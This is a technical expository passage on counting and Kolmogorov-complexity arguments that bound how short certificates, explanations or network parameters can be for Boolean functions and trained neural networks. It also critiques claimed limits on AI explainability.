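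Changing the programming language changes this number by at most a constant, a result known as the invariance theorem. The proof for two general-purpose languages A and B uses an interpreter for B written in A. Attaching the shortest B program that prints a given table to this interpreter, with a marker to show where the interpreter ends, gives an A program that prints the table. The complexity in A is therefore at most the complexity in B plus the length of the interpreter and marker. An interpreter for A written in B gives the inequality in the other direction. Neither interpreter depends on the table, so the same constant works for every table.

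The constant can still be large. A 100-kilobyte interpreter takes 800,000 bits, which is 38% of the truth table for a function of 21 bits. For a function of 30 bits, the table has more than a billion rows, and the interpreter is less than 0.1% of its size. For functions of three bits, Kolmogorov complexity depends mostly on the choice of language.

The same reasoning applies to checkers, because a program can contain a checker and a certificate, go through all the inputs, and print the output that the certificate establishes for each one. If a table has a certificate of k bits, its complexity is therefore at most k plus roughly the length of the checker. Suppose a table with 30 input bits has a complexity of at least N − 20. Then no 100-kilobyte checker that a computer can run accepts a certificate for it that is much more than 800,000 bits shorter than the table itself, which is about a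 billion bits long. Almost all tables are this complex, although beyond a certain level of complexity no fixed set of axioms can prove this of any particular table.

### What "most functions" means

In all of these results, "most" refers to a uniform draw, where every function is equally likely, as if fair coin flips filled in the truth table. A different distribution can change the conclusion. If each row is 1 with probability 10% instead of 50%, the table almost always has a description of about 0.47 × N bits, because far fewer tables have so few 1s. If the draw includes only symmetric functions, n + 1 bits are always enough.

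In 1949, Shannon noticed that relays in real telephone equipment had far fewer contacts than his theorem about random functions would suggest. He reasoned that engineers do not pick functions at random. They can often choose a simple function for the job, and most jobs break down into many smaller jobs.

The counting argument does not identify any specific hard function. Choosing each entry of a truth table by coin flip will almost certainly produce one, but the argument gives no way to confirm that a given table is hard.

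### Constructing a hard function

We can define a function that needs a large circuit by listing all the truth tables for n input bits in alphabetical order and taking the first one that no circuit with fewer than 2^n/n gates computes. Shannon's bound guarantees that such a table exists when n is large enough. In principle, a computer could find it by checking each table against every circuit below that size.

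This function can be defined in a few lines, so it has a short program and its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, although its circuit complexity is close to the maximum. The program can be short because it can search for an enormous amount of time, whereas a circuit evaluates each gate once. So a lower bound on circuit size, even for a function we can define exactly, does not rule out a short certificate for a slow checker.

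Complexity theorists therefore ask how much computing power it takes to produce a hard table. Chen and colleagues trace the history back to 1982, when Ravi Kannan found a hard function in a class called the third level of the exponential-time hierarchy. In 1999 Miltersen, Vinodchandran and Watanabe improved this with a binary search for the first hard table. The search takes exponential time and needs an oracle, an imaginary device that can determine in one step whether a given range contains a table that no small circuit computes. For the next two decades, nobody could prove a bound close to 2^n/n for a smaller class.

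In 2023, Chen and colleagues treated the pigeonhole principle as a search problem. Their approach can be described with a machine that reads a circuit description of 2^n − 1 bits and prints the circuit's truth table, which has 2^n bits. The machine has too few inputs to produce every table, and any table it misses is hard. The general task of finding a string that such a machine never prints is called the range avoidance problem. A random guess works at least half of the time, but different guesses give different tables, and defining a function requires a single table.

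They choose one hard truth table by working through a sequence of increasing input lengths, starting with a slow brute-force search at the shortest. At each length, either a fast procedure reproduces the table that the slow one would find, or its failure gives a way to construct a hard table at the next length. The input lengths grow faster than the running times, so if the construction has not already succeeded, it is efficient by the end of the sequence. This places a function that needs 2^n/n gates in symmetric exponential time, provided that the procedure also receives one bit of advice for each input length, indicating whether the construction works at that length.

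Symmetric exponential time can be defined using certificates. A checker running in exponential time reads the input and two strings, as if from two rival advocates. Each advocate has a string that makes the checker give the right answer whatever the other submits. The strings can be about as long as the truth table, or a fixed power of that length, so nobody could use this to compute a hard function of 64 bits in practice.

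Another result in the same work comes close to Kolmogorov's version of the limit. For any constant k and any α(n) that grows without limit, however slowly, the same class contains a function that no algorithm running in time 2^(kn) can compute at every input length, even with a helper string of 2^n − α(n) bits for each length. The helper string acts as a certificate for recovering the function, and the algorithm acts as a checker with limited time. An explicit function can therefore be almost incompressible for a checker with this time limit.

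Zeyong Li removed the need for the advice bit in a paper presented in 2024. Hitchcock (2026), in *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time*, then showed that hard functions are typical of the class, in a different sense from Shannon's. This sense is defined by a game in which two players take turns extending an infinite list of outputs, which covers every input of every length. The second player wins if the finished list needs circuits of about 2^n/n gates at infinitely many input lengths. To guarantee a win, this player fills in 0s on each turn up to the end of the current input length, then adds the hard table that Li's algorithm produces for the next one. This strategy shows that the set of hard functions is large in a topological sense, but it does not give a probability. Hitchcock leaves open whether even the functions with polynomial-size circuits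 have measure zero in the class, which would be closer to Shannon's statement. For a smaller class, exponential time with an oracle for NP, he proves the topological result only under an unproven hypothesis.

Much less is known about functions that people might want to compute. Jukna wrote in 2012 that nobody could yet prove a lower bound for any of them that grew faster than a constant times n in circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Zwick (1991), in *A 4n Lower Bound on the Combinational Complexity*, proved that certain simple functions need at least 4n gates, minus a constant, in circuits that allow every kind of two-input gate except XOR and its negation. One of these functions outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is a multiple of three. For 64 input bits, Zwick's bound is about 256 gates, while almost every function on 64 bits needs more than 2^58.

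## Adjusting the count for approximate, partial and case-by-case claims

The basic pigeonhole bound assumes that each certificate establishes one complete truth table. A claim that allows some errors or covers only some inputs can be true of many functions, and one certificate can work for all of them. To adjust the count, we divide the total number of functions by the largest number that one certificate can work for. The base-2 logarithm of the result is roughly the number of bits that most functions need.

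### Allowing some wrong outputs

Suppose a certificate may give the wrong output on up to a share e of the inputs. The checker still reads a complete table from it, but up to eN of the rows may be wrong. With eight rows and one permitted error, each table is acceptable for nine functions, the one it describes and the eight that differ from it in a single row. Since 256/9 is slightly more than 28, covering all 256 functions takes at least 29 certificates. A code invented by Richard Hamming comes close to this minimum. It has 16 seven-row tables, and every possible seven-row table differs from one of them in at most one row. Recording the eighth row exactly doubles the count to 32 certificates, so five bits are enough instead of eight.

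For e up to 1/2, the number of tables within eN errors of a given table is at most 2^(H(e)N), where H is the binary entropy function:

H(e) = −e × log2 e − (1 − e) × log2(1 − e).

If a certificate may be wrong on a fraction e of the N truth-table entries, it can describe at most 2^(H(e)N) functions, where H(e) is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 when e is 0 to 1 when e is 1/2. Covering all 2^N functions therefore takes at least 2^((1−H(e))N) certificates, so most functions still need about (1 − H(e))N bits. The share of functions that can save more than c bits beyond this is less than 2^−c, as in the exact case.

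| Errors allowed | Minimum share of the table | Minimum bits with 21 input bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9% | 2.07 million |
| 1% | 91.9% | 1.93 million |
| 5% | 71.4% | 1.50 million |
| 10% | 53.1% | 1.11 million |
| 25% | 18.9% | 396,000 |
| 40% | 2.9% | 61,000 |

Allowing errors in 1% of the rows shortens a certificate by up to about 8% of the table's length, because it takes about eight bits to say where each error is. With 21 input bits, 1% is about 21,000 rows, and a list of their positions takes about 169,000 bits. Adding this list to an approximate certificate makes it exact, so the approximate certificate can be at most about 169,000 bits shorter than the shortest exact one.

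The count also works for functions with more than two possible outputs, but a wrong row can then contain any of several wrong values. The largest-of-four networks of Gross and colleagues have 64 possible outputs. If up to 5% of the rows may be wrong, one certificate can cover at most about 2^9,820,000 functions with the same inputs and possible outputs. Nearly all such functions therefore still need a certificate of about 91 million bits, compared with 101 million for an exact one.

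A simple way to use a 10% error allowance is to copy 80% of the rows and fill in the rest with whichever value is more common among them. At most half of the filled-in rows are wrong. The certificate is then about 80% as long as the table, well above the 53% that the entropy formula requires. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, prove a covering result that closes this gap. The number of tables needed to come within e of every possible table is at most a power of N times the simple ratio, which adds only a multiple of log N bits to the certificate. The checker would contain a fixed list of these tables, and the certificate would give the position of one close to the function. With 21 input bits and 10% errors, the list would have about 2^1,100,000 entries. This is far too many to use in practice, but the count places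 no limit on the checker's work.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) overstates a limit of this type. It claims that for nearly every function on n bits, any explanation of up to about 2^n − n bits gets at least a quarter of the outputs wrong. But copying slightly more than half of the rows and filling in the rest with their more common value gets fewer than a quarter wrong, and it takes little more than half the table's length. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which multiplies the number of explanations by the probability that a given one is this accurate. That probability is at most 2^(−0.18 × 2^n), so the product is small only if there are fewer than about 2^(0.18 × 2^n) explanations. The argument therefore works only for explanations up to 18% of the table's length. The entropy formula raises this to 19%, and the covering result rules out anything much higher.

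Individual tables can behave differently from typical ones. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that there is a table whose exact description takes about 73% of N bits, and whose description with a sixth of the rows wrong takes about 8%. Allowing a third of the rows to be wrong saves almost nothing more. For a typical table, the corresponding figures are 100%, 35% and 8%. The unusual figures fit a table that starts from a description of 0.08N bits and then has a random sixth of its rows flipped, because recording the flips takes another 0.65N bits.

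They also describe an experiment on a picture of a cross with random noise added, using a compression program in place of Kolmogorov complexity. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. At about 250 bits, the best approximation to the noisy picture differed from the clean cross in only three pixels. A short approximate description can therefore capture nearly all of a table's structure even when most of the exact description is noise.

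### Claims about some of the inputs

The share e gives every row equal weight. A claim may instead concern only M particular inputs, such as those whose outputs a network has memorized, and allow any outputs on the other rows. M inputs can be labeled with single bits in 2^M ways, and a certificate that establishes all the labels can be valid for only one labeling. Most labelings therefore need certificates of about M bits, however many other inputs are possible. The brute-force proof also shrinks, from 2^n rows to M. For 1,000 memorized inputs of 30 bits each, it takes 1,000 runs instead of more than a billion.

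Longer labels need proportionately more bits, so 1,000 random seven-digit telephone numbers take about 23,300 bits. Finding out how much a trained language model has memorized requires measurement.

This count assumes that the checker knows which inputs the claim concerns. If the certificate must also name them, we count pairs of an input set and a labeling. *Static Retrieval Revisited* (Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum for v-bit labels as log2 C(U, M) + Mv bits, where U is the number of possible inputs and C(U, M) is the number of ways to choose M of them. For the 1,000 inputs with one-bit labels, naming the inputs takes about 21,500 bits and labeling them takes 1,000.

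A certificate can avoid nearly all of the naming cost if it only has to be right about the M inputs, without identifying them. Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Value-Dynamic Retrieval*, give a short construction for this:

1. A fixed rule assigns a random-looking string of M bits to every possible input. We want the strings of the M relevant inputs to be linearly independent, which means that no string is the XOR of some of the others.
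2. If they are independent, a system of M linear equations has a solution z, which is another string of M bits. For each relevant input, the label is the parity of the positions where both z and the input's string have a 1.
3. Random strings are independent with probability at least 1/4. A fairly short list of rules therefore contains a suitable one for every possible set of M inputs, and the checker can contain the whole list from the start.

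The certificate consists of z and the position of a suitable rule in the list. In the example, the position takes about 17 bits, for a total of about 1,017. The checker can then compute the label of any of the 1,000 inputs, but it returns an arbitrary bit for any other input and cannot determine whether an input is one of the 1,000.

As an intermediate option, the same construction can store a random seven-bit fingerprint for each of the 1,000 inputs. The checker then accepts all 1,000 and wrongly accepts about one in 128 of the others.

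| What the certificate provides for 1,000 inputs of 30 bits | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 1,000 |
| Labels, and recognition with one false match in 128 | 8,000 |
| Labels and an exact list of the inputs | 22,500 |
| The full truth table | 1.07 billion |

Making labels quick to find or possible to change later takes additional space. Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that if labels are about log2 M bits long and the checker must find each one in a constant number of steps, the extra space has to grow in proportion to M. Hu and colleagues (2026) consider labels that someone can change later without a list of the inputs. This takes about 1.44 extra bits per input when the labels are long and the set of possible inputs is large.

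One formula covers errors, open rows and unequal numbers of 0s and 1s. Pippenger (1976), in *Information Theory and the Complexity of Boolean Functions*, considers tables with a share d of the rows left open and a share p of the remaining rows equal to 1. If a share e of the specified rows may be wrong, the complexity falls to

(1 − d) × [H(p) − H(e)]

times that of an arbitrary complete table. Pippenger proves this for the size of circuits and formulas, and the lower bound in bits follows from the same count as before. For example, take 21 input bits, with half of the rows open, 10% of the rest equal to 1 and 1% errors. The factor is about 0.19, which leaves about 407,000 of the original 2,097,152 bits. If 10% errors were acceptable, the factor would be zero, because "always output 0" would be accurate enough.

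### Yes-or-no and average claims

Counting gives no useful lower bound on certificate length for claims such as "the network never outputs 1" or "its accuracy is at least 95%". One string could be the certificate for every function for which the claim is true, and the other functions need no certificate.

This is consistent with the 91 million bits it takes to establish 95% of the outputs of a typical largest-of-four function, because that figure applies when the certificate has to supply the outputs. When the claim is that a network picks the largest number at least 95% of the time, the checker already knows the correct outputs, and a single certificate could serve every function that is close enough to them. Even the exact accuracy has only 16,777,217 possible values, so it takes about 24 bits to write down.

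ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that a short explanation of a network's structure should let us estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The first version of the proposal had a problem because the explanation could simply state the average. The revised version gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires good estimates of the average output for randomly chosen contexts. If there are many contexts, the explanation is too short to list all the averages.

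A sound checker also has to verify a stated average. If it can read only the function's outputs, it must read all N rows to prove that the average is 0, because any row it skips could contain a 1. This holds even if the checker uses the outputs it has already read to choose the next row, since changing an unread row does not affect those outputs.

By the same reasoning, proving that a largest-of-four network is at least 95% accurate means finding at least 15,938,356 correct rows.

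Random sampling avoids this bound because it gives only a probabilistic guarantee. If about 3,000 randomly sampled rows contain no 1, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one row in 1,000 contains a 1, however large the table is. Sampling is much less useful for showing that the table has no 1s at all. If exactly one row contains a 1, a sample without repeats finds it with probability equal to the share of rows sampled, so a 95% chance of finding it requires sampling 95% of the table.

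More generally, *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* cites a limit on how far randomness can reduce the number of queries when every table must either meet a claim or fail it. If a randomized procedure decides the claim with R queries and a small chance of error on any table, a deterministic procedure needs at most a constant multiple of R³ queries. Random sampling can reduce the number much further when either answer is allowed for tables that only just fail the claim.

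ARC illustrates the difference between sampling and deduction with a network whose known structure suggests an average output of 0. Suppose the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. An estimator that relies only on deduction should return 100/2^n, because nothing known about the structure connects those 100 inputs to the others.

### Splitting the inputs into cases

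A proof can be shorter than brute force if it handles many inputs at once. ARC gives the example of a circuit that reads 100 bits but whose output depends only on the first 10. Once this is established, there are 1,024 cases to check instead of 2^100. If the 1,024 outputs have no further pattern, the only way to find their exact average is to check them all.

Each case in a proof by cases is a box, a set of inputs where some bits are fixed and the others are free. A box with k free bits contains 2^k inputs. The boxes together cover every input, and the function is constant on each box.

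Random functions have few large constant boxes. A random function is constant on a given box with k free bits with probability 2 × 2^(−2^k), because all 2^k values in the box have to match. There are C(n, k) × 2^(n−k) boxes with k free bits, since we choose which bits are free and then set the others. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of constant boxes. The expected numbers for 20 input bits are as follows.

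| Free bits | Rows in each box | Expected number of constant boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,242,880 |
| 2 | 4 | 6,225,920 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,167,360 |
| 4 | 16 | 9,690 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.00000000007 |

The expected number of constant boxes with five free bits is about 0.24, so at least 76% of functions have none. These functions have no larger constant boxes either, because a larger one would contain a constant box with five free bits. Each case therefore covers at most 16 of the 1,048,576 rows, so the proof needs at least 65,536 cases.

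We can improve this bound because a typical function has only about 9,690 boxes of 16 rows. If every case covered eight rows, there would be 131,072 cases. Replacing two eight-row boxes with a 16-row box saves at most one case, so a typical function needs at least about 121,000 cases. This calculation allows cases to overlap. *Nearly optimal separations between communication (or query) complexity and partitions* (2015) describes *unambiguous* certificates, which do not allow overlaps. This restriction can only increase the number of cases.

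Splitting a random function into cases doesn't save any bits, either. There are about 149 million boxes with three free bits, and specifying which 121,000 of them to use takes nearly 12 bits per box, before we record any outputs. Each box covers only eight rows, which take eight bits in the truth table.

For larger n, *On the Complexity of Hazard-Free Formulas* (2024) uses the same calculation to show that, with high probability, a random function has no box of all 1s with more than log2 n free bits. With a million input bits, each case would therefore leave at most 19 free.

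Complexity theorists have studied these lists of cases in the form of disjunctive normal forms, or DNFs. A DNF is an OR of terms, and each term is an AND of input bits or their negations. A term describes one box on which the function is always 1, so the terms together must cover all the 1s in the table and none of the 0s. Pippenger (2001), in *The Shortest Disjunctive Normal Form of a Random Boolean Function*, shows that the average number of terms in the shortest DNF is, for large n, between 1 and about 1.54 times

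2^n / (log2 n × log2 log2 n).

Kuznetsov proved the lower bound in 1980 by counting, and Pippenger gives a shorter proof using entropy. A DNF determines its function, so specifying the DNF takes at least 2^n bits on average. Boxes with many free bits are so rarely all 1s that they account for almost none of this total. Specifying which of the other boxes appear takes about log2 n × log2 log2 n bits per term, and dividing 2^n by that gives the bound.

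The formula is unreliable for small n. It gives about 115,000 terms at 20 input bits, but Pippenger cautions that no asymptotic result in this area suits functions with fewer than about 20 inputs. The error factor in the new upper bound does not become small until n is at least 65,536. Counting the boxes directly is safer at 20 input bits.

A DNF that is allowed errors can use larger boxes. In *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, Blais and Tan (2013) use some of the allowed errors to turn a small random share of the 0s into 1s, which creates more boxes of all 1s, and then select some of those boxes at random. For any constant share of errors, this gives every function a DNF with at most a constant multiple of 2^n/log2 n terms. Almost every function still needs at least a constant multiple of 2^n/n terms.

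Allowing more flexible cases does not greatly reduce the number needed. If each case takes at most b bits to specify, s cases take at most s × b bits, so most functions need at least about N/b cases. For example, a case could be a halfspace, the set of inputs on which a weighted sum of the bits exceeds a threshold. There are at most 2^(n²) halfspaces, so each takes at most n² bits to specify. With 20 input bits, that is 400 bits, and almost every function needs more than 2,600 halfspaces. Blais and Tan prove a similar bound for approximations. For almost every function, an intersection of halfspaces that matches the function on all but a small constant share of inputs needs at least some constant multiple of 2^n/n² halfspaces.

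### Parity

A function that needs many cases can still have a short certificate. The standard example is parity, which outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. Flipping any bit changes the output, so parity is not constant on any box with a free bit. With 20 input bits, each of the 1,048,576 inputs therefore needs its own case. The shortest DNF has 524,288 terms, one for each input with an odd number of 1s, and no function on 20 bits needs more terms.

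Parity has a tiny circuit. A chain of 19 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, computes it for 20 bits. Each XOR gate takes four AND, OR and NOT gates to build, for a total of 76. The phrase "XOR all the bits" describes the function in 128 bits at eight bits a character, while nearly every function on 20 bits needs about a million bits.

Measured by the number of cases, parity is therefore harder than a random function. Pippenger describes DNFs as an isolated exception. For circuits and most other kinds of formula, typical functions need close to the maximum size, but as DNFs they need noticeably fewer terms than the maximum, which parity reaches.

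Allowing errors also changes the ranking. Blais and Tan construct a DNF with 2^((1−2e)n) terms that computes parity on all but a fraction e of inputs. With 10% errors and 100 input bits, that is 2^80 terms, compared with 2^99 for exact computation. For large n, approximating parity therefore takes an exponentially smaller DNF than approximating almost any other function, although computing parity exactly takes the largest.

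A proof that follows the circuit gate by gate needs no case-by-case check. The first XOR gate outputs the parity of the first two bits, and each later gate includes one more bit. Gate k therefore outputs the parity of the first k + 1 bits, so 19 short steps establish the output for all 1,048,576 inputs.

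## Adding the network's own size to the count

Parity has a short description because a small circuit computes it. Similarly, a neural network's weights describe its whole function, because anyone who has them can compute any row of its truth table, however long the table is. The size of the weight file therefore limits how much of the network's behavior can be incompressible.

### The parameter ceiling

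A fixed architecture with P parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in b bits, has 2^(Pb) possible settings. Each setting computes one function, and several may compute the same one, so the architecture can compute at most 2^(Pb) functions. A checker with the architecture built in can read the Pb bits as a certificate and recover the function by running the network.

The transformer that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers has few enough parameters to count by hand. It represents each of its 64 tokens as a vector of 32 numbers and has a single attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions.

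| Part of the network | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 64 × 32 | 2,048 |
| Position embeddings | 4 × 32 | 128 |
| Query, key, value and output matrices | 32 × 32 each | 4,096 |
| Unembedding, which scores each possible output | 32 × 64 | 2,048 |
| Total | | 8,320 |

At 32 bits per parameter, the weights take 266,240 bits, or about 33 kilobytes. The truth table has 64^4 rows and takes about 100 million bits, 378 times as many. The architecture can therefore compute fewer than one in 2^100,000,000 of the functions with these inputs and outputs. Every function it can compute has a certificate of about 33 kilobytes.

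Even 266,240 bits is more than the function needs, because different weights can compute the same thing. The query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, so we can multiply one by any invertible 32 × 32 matrix and undo the change in the other. The value and output matrices have the same freedom, and so do the coordinates of the 32-number vectors that run through the network. Each freedom makes 32² = 1,024 of the parameters redundant. In exact arithmetic, 5,248 numbers could replace the 8,320, although rounding complicates the saving in a real weight file.

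The ceiling also shows how large a network must be to store a random table. If coin flips fill in all 16,777,216 rows, a network that reproduces them almost certainly needs about 100 million bits of parameters. That is 3.1 million parameters at 32 bits each, so the network is about as large as the table it stores. The 8,320-parameter model can store at most about 44,000 random rows, and training may not reach that limit. Precision matters as much as the number of parameters, since a single parameter of unlimited precision could hold the entire table in its digits.

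The gap is far larger for a language model. A model with seven billion parameters at eight bits each has 56 billion bits. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens, so a model of this size could store 22 arbitrary bits for each pair. There are about 127 trillion triples, which leaves one bit for every 2,300 of them. For longer inputs, the model has to produce its outputs from something much more compact than a list of them, though the count does not imply that a person could understand it.

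A small weight file also doesn't make claims about the network easy to prove, because checking a specification still takes computation. If the checker can see only the network's inputs and outputs, the ceiling may not help at all. *Machine-learnable Sets* (Elser and Lal, 2026) estimates how many examples single out one member of a class that k bits can specify. If each example supplies I bits of information, slightly more than k/I examples should be enough. This estimate assumes that the members of the class behave alike in a certain statistical sense. Without such an assumption, two settings of the weights could produce truth tables that differ in a single row, and a sound checker would have to look at that row to tell them apart.

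### Computing more features than neurons

The same count gives a minimum size for an architecture that must be able to compute every function in some class. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use it to study how many parameters a network needs to compute new features from old ones in superposition. A layer is in superposition if it has more features than neurons, which is possible because only a few features are active on any one input.

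Their lower bound considers any fixed procedure T that takes a parameter string and an input. T can be a network with any layout and any activation function, and it does not even have to be computable. Suppose that T can compute each of the 2^k functions in a class, given the right parameters. The proof turns the parameters into a way of sending messages:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a list that pairs each function with a different k-bit message.
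2. To send a message, Alice looks up its function and sends Bob the parameters for that function.
3. Bob runs T with those parameters on every input. The outputs identify the function, because no two functions in the class have the same table.
4. Bob looks up the function in the list and reads off the message.

There are too few short strings to give each function in a class F its own. Adler and Shavit conclude that almost every function in F needs at least log2|F| bits of parameters. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because the pigeonhole bound only shows that few functions can be encoded in far fewer bits. But the original statement holds for a network with a fixed number P of parameters at a fixed precision of b bits each. Every parameter string then has the same length, so Pb must be at least log2|F|.

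Their simplest example is a network that rearranges m features into a different order. There are m! possible rearrangements, and for a million features, log2(m!) is about 18.5 million bits. If a single square matrix with eight-bit weights does the rearranging, it needs more than 1,500 neurons on each side. Representing the input takes far fewer bits, since identifying the two active features out of a million takes only 39. Known methods can represent m features with a number of neurons proportional to log m. Rearranging them takes many more because the network's weights must specify which of the m! possible functions it computes.

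The main example is a layer whose m′ outputs are each the AND of two input features, which requires parameters totaling at least a constant multiple of m′ log m′ bits. If the network has a fixed number of square layers and a constant number of bits per weight, it needs at least a constant multiple of √(m′ log m′) neurons. So such a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most a constant multiple of n²/log n of these features. According to Adler and Shavit, nobody had previously ruled out a number exponential in n.

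They also give a construction that comes close to this limit when at most a few inputs are active at once. The simplest version assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs there. Each active input adds 1 to those neurons, and a bias subtracts 1. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, then leaves a 1 only if both inputs are active. The sets overlap, so the network averages over each set and applies a threshold to remove stray activity. Inputs that feed many ANDs need separate treatment. The full construction uses on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons, only a factor of √(log m′) above the lower bound. Later work by Adler and others found the same technique in small networks trained by gradient descent.

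The bound on neurons depends on the layers being square. Adler and Shavit note that an earlier construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni uses fewer neurons than the bound would allow. In that construction, every input and output feature has its own coordinate and only the hidden layer is in superposition. The weight matrices are therefore wider, so the construction does not conflict with the bound on bits.

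Much of the total comes from specifying the order of the outputs. With 1,000 input features and 1,000 ANDs, it takes about 18,900 bits to specify the ANDs in order, but only about 10,400 to specify them as an unordered set. Inside a network the order is arbitrary because the next layer can be wired to match, just as renumbering the gates does not change what a circuit computes. The unordered figure is therefore more relevant to a complete network. Adler and Shavit prove weaker bounds for that case and list the reliance on ordering as a limitation.

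The argument also covers networks that are wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs. Bob's table then contains errors, so he picks the function in the class that is closest to it. He always picks the right one if every two functions in the class differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, which is the principle behind error-correcting codes. For rearrangements of 1,000 features, tested one feature at a time, allowing 10% errors reduces the bound from about 8,500 bits to 6,600.

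For ANDs, the result depends heavily on which inputs count. There are 499,500 ways to make exactly two of 1,000 features active, and only 1,000 of them make any of the 1,000 ANDs true. A network that always outputs zeros is therefore right on 99.8% of these inputs and needs no parameters. To get a useful bound, Adler and Shavit measure errors only on the inputs that make an AND true.

As with Shannon's circuits, these limits apply to most members of a class, not all. The class also includes the rearrangement that leaves every feature in place, which a network can be designed to compute with no parameters. Adler and Shavit say that their theorem gives no bound for any particular function, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the bounds as holding for specified families of tasks. A trained network computes one function, and the theorem does not rule out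 that this function is among the simple ones.

Adler and Shavit suggest a way to apply the counting argument to language models. They imagine shuffling a training corpus of r words into many different orders and training the same architecture on each version. If any two sufficiently different orders produced substantially different functions, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits. They do not attempt to prove this assumption, and it cannot hold for a large corpus and a model of ordinary size. Swapping two copies of the same word changes nothing, so with a fixed vocabulary the number of bits can grow only in proportion to r. A trillion words of ordinary text also have more than 2^1,000,000,000,000 distinct orders, while a model with 56 billion bits of parameters can compute at most 2^56,000,000,000 functions, so vast numbers of different orders must produce the same function.

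### Rao's complexity gap theorem

Rao states a limit on one particular trained model, which would be more useful than a limit on most members of a class. Rao defines an explanation of a model f as a function g with the same input and output spaces, and measures its simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(g). According to the complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a certain constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. According to a companion theorem, the simplest exact explanation has complexity exactly K(f).

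Both statements are true when "exact" means agreement on every input, but they are nearly trivial. If g and f agree on every input, they are the same function, and a function cannot be simpler than itself. This observation is the entire proof of the complexity gap theorem, and the constant is unnecessary.

Rao takes the companion theorem to mean that no representation simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly. This is right if "the model itself" means the shortest program for the function, which has length K(f). But people usually mean the weight file, which can be far longer than K(f).

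Part of the difference arises because computers store weights inefficiently. Many language models use bf16, a 16-bit format with eight bits for the exponent, which sets the number's scale. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in the models it examined, and that the exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information. Recoding the exponents shrinks the models to about 70% of their size without changing any output. *ZipServ* (2026) estimates that a 16-bit weight needs only about 10.6 bits. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, report 11 to 12 bits per weight for models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

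Tan and colleagues calculate these figures, which they present as the minimum for any lossless encoding, from how often each value occurs in a weight matrix. This method leaves out relations between weights. Before training, for example, a network's weights usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, so a short program and a seed reproduce them all.

The largest-of-four task leaves much more room for an explanation shorter than the weights. A network that always picked the largest number would have a 266,240-bit weight file, but one line would explain it. The trained networks are right on about 99.92% of inputs on average, which leaves about 13,400 wrong rows. We can describe such a network exactly by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. Identifying the wrong rows takes about 157,000 bits and giving the wrong answers takes at most another 80,000. The full description is about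 238,000 bits, which is shorter than the weight file even if the errors have no pattern.

A script that retrains the network can describe it in even fewer bits. The script generates random sequences of four numbers from a seed, labels each with its largest number and trains the network on them. If the software is deterministic, the script and the seed reproduce the weights exactly. A script of 5,000 characters takes 40,000 bits, about 15% of the size of the weight file, assuming the decoder already has the libraries the script uses.

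*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this for data that follows no known rule. A sender and a receiver share the architecture, the initial weights, the training procedure and all the inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, encoding each block with the predictions of a network trained on the earlier ones. Once the receiver has all the labels, it can repeat the training run to get the final network, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the weights.

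Suppose the inputs are 50,000 images in ten classes. The labels take at most 50,000 × log2(10), or about 166,000, bits. This is also enough to specify the trained network, whether it has a million parameters or a billion. The decoder must already contain the images, which is acceptable if it had them before the labels were chosen. If the labels are random and the network reproduces them all, 166,000 bits is also close to the minimum, because anyone with the images and the weights could recover the labels.

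Real labels are partly predictable, so they should take fewer bits. Yang and colleagues estimate the model's share of the total by subtracting the bits the final network would need to encode the same labels. They prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is at least the description length of the trained weights under a particular code. That code uses the probability of each set of weights when the inputs are fixed and the labels vary. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar subtraction to estimate the information in a trained model, but cautions that the method is not rigorous.

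Retraining a network takes far longer than running it, but Kolmogorov complexity does not reflect the difference. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also defines a version that, unlike Rao's theorem, limits programs to fixed amounts of time and memory. A tight time limit would exclude a program that repeats the training, and the shortest remaining description might be much closer to the size of the weight file.

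### When some inputs never occur

Rao also claims that an explanation simpler than the model must have a positive expected error, meaning its average error over inputs drawn from some probability distribution. This is false if the distribution never produces some of the inputs.

The function with the switch is a counterexample. It outputs 0 when the switch is 0 and looks up one of about a million coin flips when the switch is 1. If the switch is 0 in every input that occurs, the explanation "always output 0" has an expected error of zero and takes a few dozen characters, but the function's complexity is almost certainly about a million bits.

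Rao considers distributions that leave out some inputs, and replaces f with a function f′ that agrees with f on the inputs that occur and is simple everywhere else. Rao then argues that f′ plus the corrections for the remaining inputs would be a shorter description of f than the shortest one. But the corrections are the million coin flips, so the description is not short. An explanation with zero expected error must still be at least as complex as the simplest function that agrees with f on every input that can occur.

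Almost all of a language model's possible inputs are strings of unrelated tokens that nobody will ever type. The model's outputs on those strings could take a lot of information to describe without affecting an explanation of how it handles ordinary text.

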